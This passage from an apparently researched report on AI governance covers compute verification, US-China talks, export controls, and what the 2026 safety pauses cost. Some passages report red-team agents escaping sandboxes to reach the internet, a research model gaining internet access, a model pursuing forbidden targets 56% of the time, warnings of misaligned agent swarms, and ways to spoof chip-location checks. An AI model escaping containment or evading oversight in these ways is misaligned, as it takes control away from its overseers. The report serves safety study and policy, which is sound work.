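If 2% of chips were missing from the records, they could therefore be enough to train a frontier model in five months. The same chips could exceed the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 35 hours.

Real records also have gaps. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track its chips' location.

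One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it answers a message. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server and can't be in mainland China. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could still answer from another machine. The United States would also learn little from this method about chips that China makes for itself, so China would have to open its own factory records.

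After the declarations, inspectors would visit sites and count the chips. They could use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared sites. With cooling and other equipment, 20,000 H100s need roughly 28 megawatts, as much as a small town. A thousand need about 1.4 megawatts, which a large hospital might use, and could perform 10^24 operations in a month. Sixteen would need 22 kilowatts but would take about five years to do the same. Limits on frontier training are therefore much easier to verify than limits strict enough to stop most new models.

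### Checking what the chips compute

A declared data centre can switch between serving customers and training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale computing. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers.

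A chip could issue a signed record of the program it ran. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic between machines, could help show whether chips were exchanging data as large training runs require. Other sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use, to check whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done.

Inspectors could also repeat some of the work. The data centre would keep records of its computations and commit to them with a digital fingerprint, so that it could not change them later. Inspectors would then choose samples at random, run them again and compare the results. If 1% of the records were false, the chance of finding at least one by checking 300 samples would be about 95%:

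1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If only 0.1% of the records were false, inspectors would need about 3,000 samples. The method also requires that repeating an honestly reported computation gives a matching result. Small rounding differences between chips can prevent this, and reproducing a model's outputs exactly is one of the research problems.

Neither government would let its rival copy its best model for an inspection. The rerun could take place inside the data centre, on a sealed computer that showed inspectors only whether the results matched. Both sides would have to examine the computer first, because its maker could install a hidden way to leak data or report false matches. They would also need to protect customers' records and restrict what inspectors could demand, since a system that monitors most large-scale computing could be used for surveillance.

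The table gives a rough picture of how ready each method is.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now if manufacturers and states cooperate |
| Site inspections | Whether the declared number of chips is correct | Usable now if states admit inspectors |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now, but weak for small sites |
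| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Early products; unproven against a determined state |
| Security features in chips | Which programs ran | Partly available; need much stronger protection against tampering |
| Network taps and sensors | The kind and amount of computation | Need development and testing |
| Repeating samples of work | False records | Needs research at full scale |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, but weak where a state can punish informants |

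Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. As with any layered defence, combining the six methods helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. A government that controlled the chip factory, the data centre and the police could defeat several at once.

Hardware checks also can't easily detect research that needs few chips, such as work on more efficient training methods. Detecting violations of the draft treaty's ban on dangerous research would therefore depend mainly on employees and intelligence agencies.

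### What nuclear inspections suggest

The IAEA has decades of experience with a similar system. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, using cameras and seals as additional checks. For plutonium, the agency plans its inspections around a quantity of 8 kg, roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. A compute threshold would serve the same purpose in planning inspections of chips.

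Iraq exposed the main weakness of this approach. In the 1980s, inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq declared while the country ran a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared places. An AI agreement should include such powers from the start, because a country hiding a data centre would not declare it.

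Inspectors also need somebody to act on what they find. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that samples from North Korea didn't match the plutonium the country had declared. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

An AI agreement would be harder to verify than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in at least two ways. First, someone can copy a model's weights in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium. Second, an AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China, which lead the field and have the most secrets to protect. The nuclear treaty's strictest checks don't apply to the most powerful states, because it lets five countries keep their weapons.

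### What exists in December 2026

The two countries have a dialogue but no agreement of this kind. They held their first AI talks in September 2026 under an existing arrangement for trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Trump and Xi met later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the US statement uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

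ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or how an alert would be handled. Without a named office on each side, a warning could go unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

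Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a person involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, this promise appears in no written statement from the talks. In 2024, by contrast, both governments put in writing a narrower understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more, but its meaning is less clear, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is technically involved.

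The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published any results. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Xi may meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that the countries' trade truce expires on 10 January. Because the AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, a tariff dispute could interrupt them. The incident channel would be safer under a separate agreement that kept it open during a crisis.

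Trump's position leaves little room for stronger commitments. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

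The United Nations includes more countries but has less power over developers. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence and publishes reports but can't inspect companies, and it doesn't cover military AI. The assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 over American opposition. It scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both could help smaller countries understand the risks and take part in decisions, but neither can bind a state.

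National AI institutes also have their own network, which grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The European Union and ten countries supported the statement, including the United States and Britain but not China. The institutes launched the network in November 2024 and have since tested models together in several languages. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Shared tests would most naturally come from this kind of technical work, but China would have to join the network or work with it for the tests to support an agreement between the two leading powers, the United States and China.

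### Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement

American export controls limit which AI chips China can buy. Supporters argue that the controls preserve the American lead and give China a reason to negotiate. The United States could offer to relax them if China accepted inspections of its data centres and limits on training. A larger lead might also let American developers spend more time on safety without falling behind.

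Opponents of tighter controls argue that they encourage China to build its own industry. The Business Times calls this the strongest argument against the controls, because keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, a protected home market where it can improve its products. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. He also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If Chinese companies stop needing American chips, the United States will have less to offer, and inspectors will have fewer records they can check without China's help.

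Controls can also provoke retaliation. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of several minerals used in chips and weapons, which was widely seen as a response to chip restrictions. China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027.

The Commerce Department has nevertheless tightened its rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. This addresses a gap that had let those companies rent chips they couldn't buy. The rule also removed a separate control on exporting model weights.

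Congress may soon put stricter limits on chip sales into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

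| Bill | Main effect if passed |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; limits remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Requires tracking of the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Extends limits on chipmaking equipment to foreign suppliers after talks with allies; companies need permission to service restricted machines |

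According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Congress could then have stopped a bad deal without forbidding every sale.

The Chip Security Act would help with verification whatever happens to the other two, since an agreement would need to track chips. A fixed ban on sales is less useful in negotiations, because controls give a negotiator leverage only if someone can lift them. Leaving that decision to the president is also risky, since the administration approved H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue, which did nothing for safety. Congress could avoid both problems by keeping the ban but letting the president relax it, with congressional approval, once China had accepted specific limits and inspectors had confirmed its compliance.

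## What safety requirements cost in capability and time

Every rule discussed so far would slow AI development or limit capability, and the first real evidence of how much came in 2026. Between July and November of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, delayed it or withheld a model at least four times. Neither company has published a full account of what it lost as a result.

A safety requirement can add compliance costs, take time, reduce capability through safeguards, and delay benefits. Companies and their investors bear most of the compliance costs and lost time. The delay in benefits falls partly on people who may never have heard of the rule, such as patients waiting for a treatment.

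### Estimates of the four costs

Compliance is probably the cheapest safety requirement. There seems to be no reliable estimate of what it would cost a frontier developer to comply with all the new laws, but AVERI's estimates suggest that even the strictest audits would cost only several million dollars a year. AVERI campaigns for such audits, so it has a reason to keep its estimates low. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on audits and employs 50 compliance staff at $1 million each. The total of $55 million would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but more than half for one with $100 million.

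For ordinary products, the European Commission estimated in 2021 that the AI Act would add €6,000–7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as recruitment software. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500. Together, these costs come to about 5–9% of the system's price. The Commission was proposing the law, so it had a reason to choose low figures.

Delay costs a frontier developer much more. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. Anthropic would keep most of that during a delay because its existing models would stay on sale. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, which is only a guess, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $770 million, or 14 times the hypothetical compliance bill.

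The clearest estimate of capability lost to safeguards comes from OpenAI, which says that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, though the share varies a lot between types of work. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could therefore do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work as it could without monitoring. No outsider has confirmed the figure, and OpenAI benefits from appearing to spend heavily on safety.

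Customers lose some capability too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks largely unrelated to security. But safer models aren't always less capable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was also much better at finding software flaws.

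The harm from delayed benefits is the hardest to estimate and could be the largest. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, though he runs a company that sells AI and so has a financial interest in being optimistic. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If he is right about cancer, and a six-week delay in AI put off the cure by six weeks, about 1.15 million more people would die of it. That estimate is probably too high, because laboratory work, trials and manufacturing also take time and wouldn't all have to wait for one model.

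### What the 2026 slowdowns cost

OpenAI used its two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" but gives no figures.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips to train Astra. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, at a rental price of $3 an hour each, would have wasted about $100 million, which suggests an upper limit for the hardware part of the cost. OpenAI probably wasted less because smaller training runs continued. It still released Astra on 3 September.

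OpenAI's second training pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool used by popular web software. The pause therefore also made other companies' computers safer. Two days after the pause began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

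OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It hasn't disclosed the cost in lost sales. Its rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to regulation, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. By then, a Chinese model had nearly matched the version of Astra that OpenAI was still selling, on at least one index.

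Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to alignment, security and monitoring, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It is also setting up computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei calls the setbacks to its launches "costly", but smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time.

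Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Some of that rise may have been unrelated, since index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to Tech Trenches.

Tech Trenches also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so nobody can confirm the delay. But Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it was delaying a model "for more than a month", and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. An earlier decision to hold Mythos back from February to June probably set the company back more. Amodei later wrote that it had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

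The companies found and fixed real weaknesses during these pauses, which is good evidence that the time was useful. But each company chose when to pause and resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### How much capability a delay forgoes

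Suppose that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates. A delay then forgoes this much capability:

forgone factor = 2^(length of delay / doubling time)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 122 days, a six-week (42-day) delay reduces that length on a given date by a factor of 2^(42/122), or about 1.27. A developer whose model would have handled 32-hour tasks on that date would instead have one that handles 25-hour tasks, and would reach 32 hours six weeks later.

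| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 6 weeks | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| 60 days | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| 90 days | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.78 |

The calculation assumes that progress is steady and stops completely during the delay, but neither is quite true. If Anthropic's smaller research makes up a third of the six weeks, the factor falls to 1.17. A waiting period slows progress even less, because the developer can keep using older models to improve its next one. The calculation also assumes a single delay. If a rule added 60 days to every generation of models, the gap would grow each time.

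The last column shows that if AI speeds up research, the same 90 days forgo much more capability, but they also hold back a much larger jump that nobody has yet tested. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. At a four-month doubling time, one year means a factor of 8 and two years a factor of 64, so he was asking for far more than six weeks.

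### Why rivals cut corners

Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explored that problem with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

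Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team has to go slightly below s − Δ to win. It gains by doing so whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader must therefore keep its safety down to

s = Δ/e

or to 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the chance to 50%.

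More competitors can make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams choose safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Information can also make the race more dangerous. If the two teams learn both teams' capabilities, average safety falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, because a team with a small lead now knows that it can take few precautions without losing that lead. Public estimates of how fast each company is improving, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, could have this effect. A regulator could avoid it by collecting some of the figures in confidence.

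Anthropic's delay doesn't fit the model well, since the company slowed down in a close race. The model has one winner and one decision, but real companies share a market and can recover from losing a few months. They also care about their reputations with staff and customers. Even so, the model explains why a legal minimum could achieve more than appeals to conscience. If the law required both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the more capable team would still win, and the chance of disaster would be at most 20%. This works only if the law covers every serious competitor.

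### The legal limits on slowing down together

Companies might try to set that minimum themselves. Each can delay its own model without breaking competition law, but an agreement among rivals to delay together is risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to withhold better products looks much like one to limit supply. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, also says coordinated slowdowns raise questions about competition.

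Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the association couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

This strictness is justified because AI companies could make a pact that protects their profits and call it a safety measure. Collusion over safeguards has been alleged before. In the 1960s the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled the case in 1969.

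Companies have safer options, such as helping to write open technical standards that leave each company free to decide when to release its models. They can also lobby together for a law, since courts generally protect joint lobbying. The Justice Department sometimes tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. Congress could go further and exempt narrow safety agreements from antitrust law, provided that an agency supervises them and the exemption expires after a few years. If a regulator sets the pace, the companies don't need an agreement.

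### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The race model shows why companies may choose too little safety, but not how much safety society should want. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, addresses that question in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, society decides how many years, T, to use a powerful but dangerous AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate g and brings a chance δ that everyone dies. When society stops using the AI, consumption stops growing and the danger ends.

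Society should continue until the possible gain no longer justifies the risk, which happens when

v = g/δ

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer. Jones starts with v = 6, growth (g) of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction (δ). Then g/δ is 10, so society should stop when v reaches 10.

How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, and v is 6 + 0.1T after T years, so it reaches 10 after 40 years. At higher values of γ, people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer.

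| γ | Best number of years to use AI | Increase in consumption | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 98% |

The result depends heavily on γ and the yearly risk, δ. Changing γ from 1 to 2 cuts the best period from 40 years to less than five, even with the same technology. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all. Economists have some evidence about γ from how people treat ordinary financial risks, but nobody has a reliable way to measure δ.

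The same equations can test a safety rule. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% but slows growth to 8%. On a scale where never using AI scores 6, the best plan's score rises from 6.7 to 8.6 if γ is 1, and from 6.1 to 6.2 if γ is 2. If the rule slows growth but leaves the risk at 1%, the score for γ = 1 falls from 6.7 to 6.2. A rule that slows growth can therefore be worthwhile, but only if it also reduces the risk.

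Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer, in which case society should accept much more risk. As a simple example, someone with 40 years left to live might have 80 if AI succeeds. If she cares only about her own years of life, she would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk.

### The case that strict rules do net harm

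If AI is as useful as its developers expect, even short delays are expensive. If it raised annual growth in the world economy from 3% to 10%, a six-week delay would leave output about 0.8% lower for as long as the faster growth lasted, or roughly $1 trillion a year at today's output. The world economy has never grown that fast, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Drug regulation provides empirical evidence. After Congress tightened the rules in 1962, the number of new drugs in the United States fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1973 that patients had lost more from having fewer new drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. But the fall had begun before 1962, and some of the missing drugs may not have worked.

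Later evidence suggests that slow review was part of the problem. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. A well-staffed AI regulator could reduce the losses from delay in the same way.

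Strict American rules could also help China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay could use up almost a quarter of the lead. A permanently slower pace would shrink the lead more over time. If American progress doubled every five months and Chinese progress every four, the United States would lose about 2.4 months of its lead each year, and a six-month lead would disappear in two and a half years.

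That assumes China can keep up its pace without American models to learn from. thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself, and says the United States has other ways to restrain it. A delay can even protect the lead if the company uses the time to secure its weights. Otherwise China could steal the finished model and catch up at once.

Existing companies may gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. After Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video startup, made critics' favourite version of this argument, that companies with many lawyers write the rules and then use them to keep others out. Europe's 2018 privacy law supports the worry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that Google and Facebook gained market share. In Fortune (2026), Amodei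 replies to a similar charge that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". The European law covered small firms as well as large ones, while American frontier laws exempt most small developers, though any company hoping to catch up with the leaders would eventually have to comply.

Rules written too early can also regulate the wrong thing, as the 2023 compute threshold did. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense that year because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. A law that Congress passes now could become outdated just as quickly unless an agency can revise it.

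### The case that strict rules pay for themselves

A small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a large loss. In the cancer example, a six-week delay led to 1.15 million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 7,000. Nobody can show or rule out that six weeks would achieve this, and the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

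Smaller disasters also matter. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months of September, a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His company would benefit if its customers and regulators valued caution, so his forecast needs outside support. But if a delay reduced the chance of a $300 billion loss by one percentage point, it would save $3 billion on average, about four times the rough estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue.

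The 2026 pauses are some evidence that extra work can reduce danger. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued forbidden targets 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself and attributes the improvement to several long-running projects as well as its recent changes. The September pause is stronger evidence in one respect, because the agents' escapes showed that the flaws were real.

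A serious accident could also hurt careful companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that an incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Germany reacted this way to the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, permanently shutting eight of its own reactors within months. Each AI company therefore has an interest in its rivals' safety, and a common rule is one of the few ways to protect that interest.

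The evidence that regulation increases adoption is weaker. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which sells advice on AI governance, 46% of people were willing to trust AI and 70% thought it needed regulation. But hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots without waiting for new laws. Trust may matter more to a hospital or a bank, which could be liable for an AI system's mistakes.

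### Public opinion

Wiblin, a podcast host who wants to slow AI down, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules delay development. He doesn't name the pollster, but a Gallup survey from spring 2025 found nearly the same result. He also says that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

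These answers give legislators room to act, but they don't show how much people would give up. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security and didn't say how long the delay would be or what people would lose. Someone might accept a six-week delay to a chatbot but object to a two-year delay to a cancer drug. According to Wiblin, AI also wasn't among the three most important issues in the November elections. Pollsters could learn more by asking people to choose between specific delays and reductions in risk.
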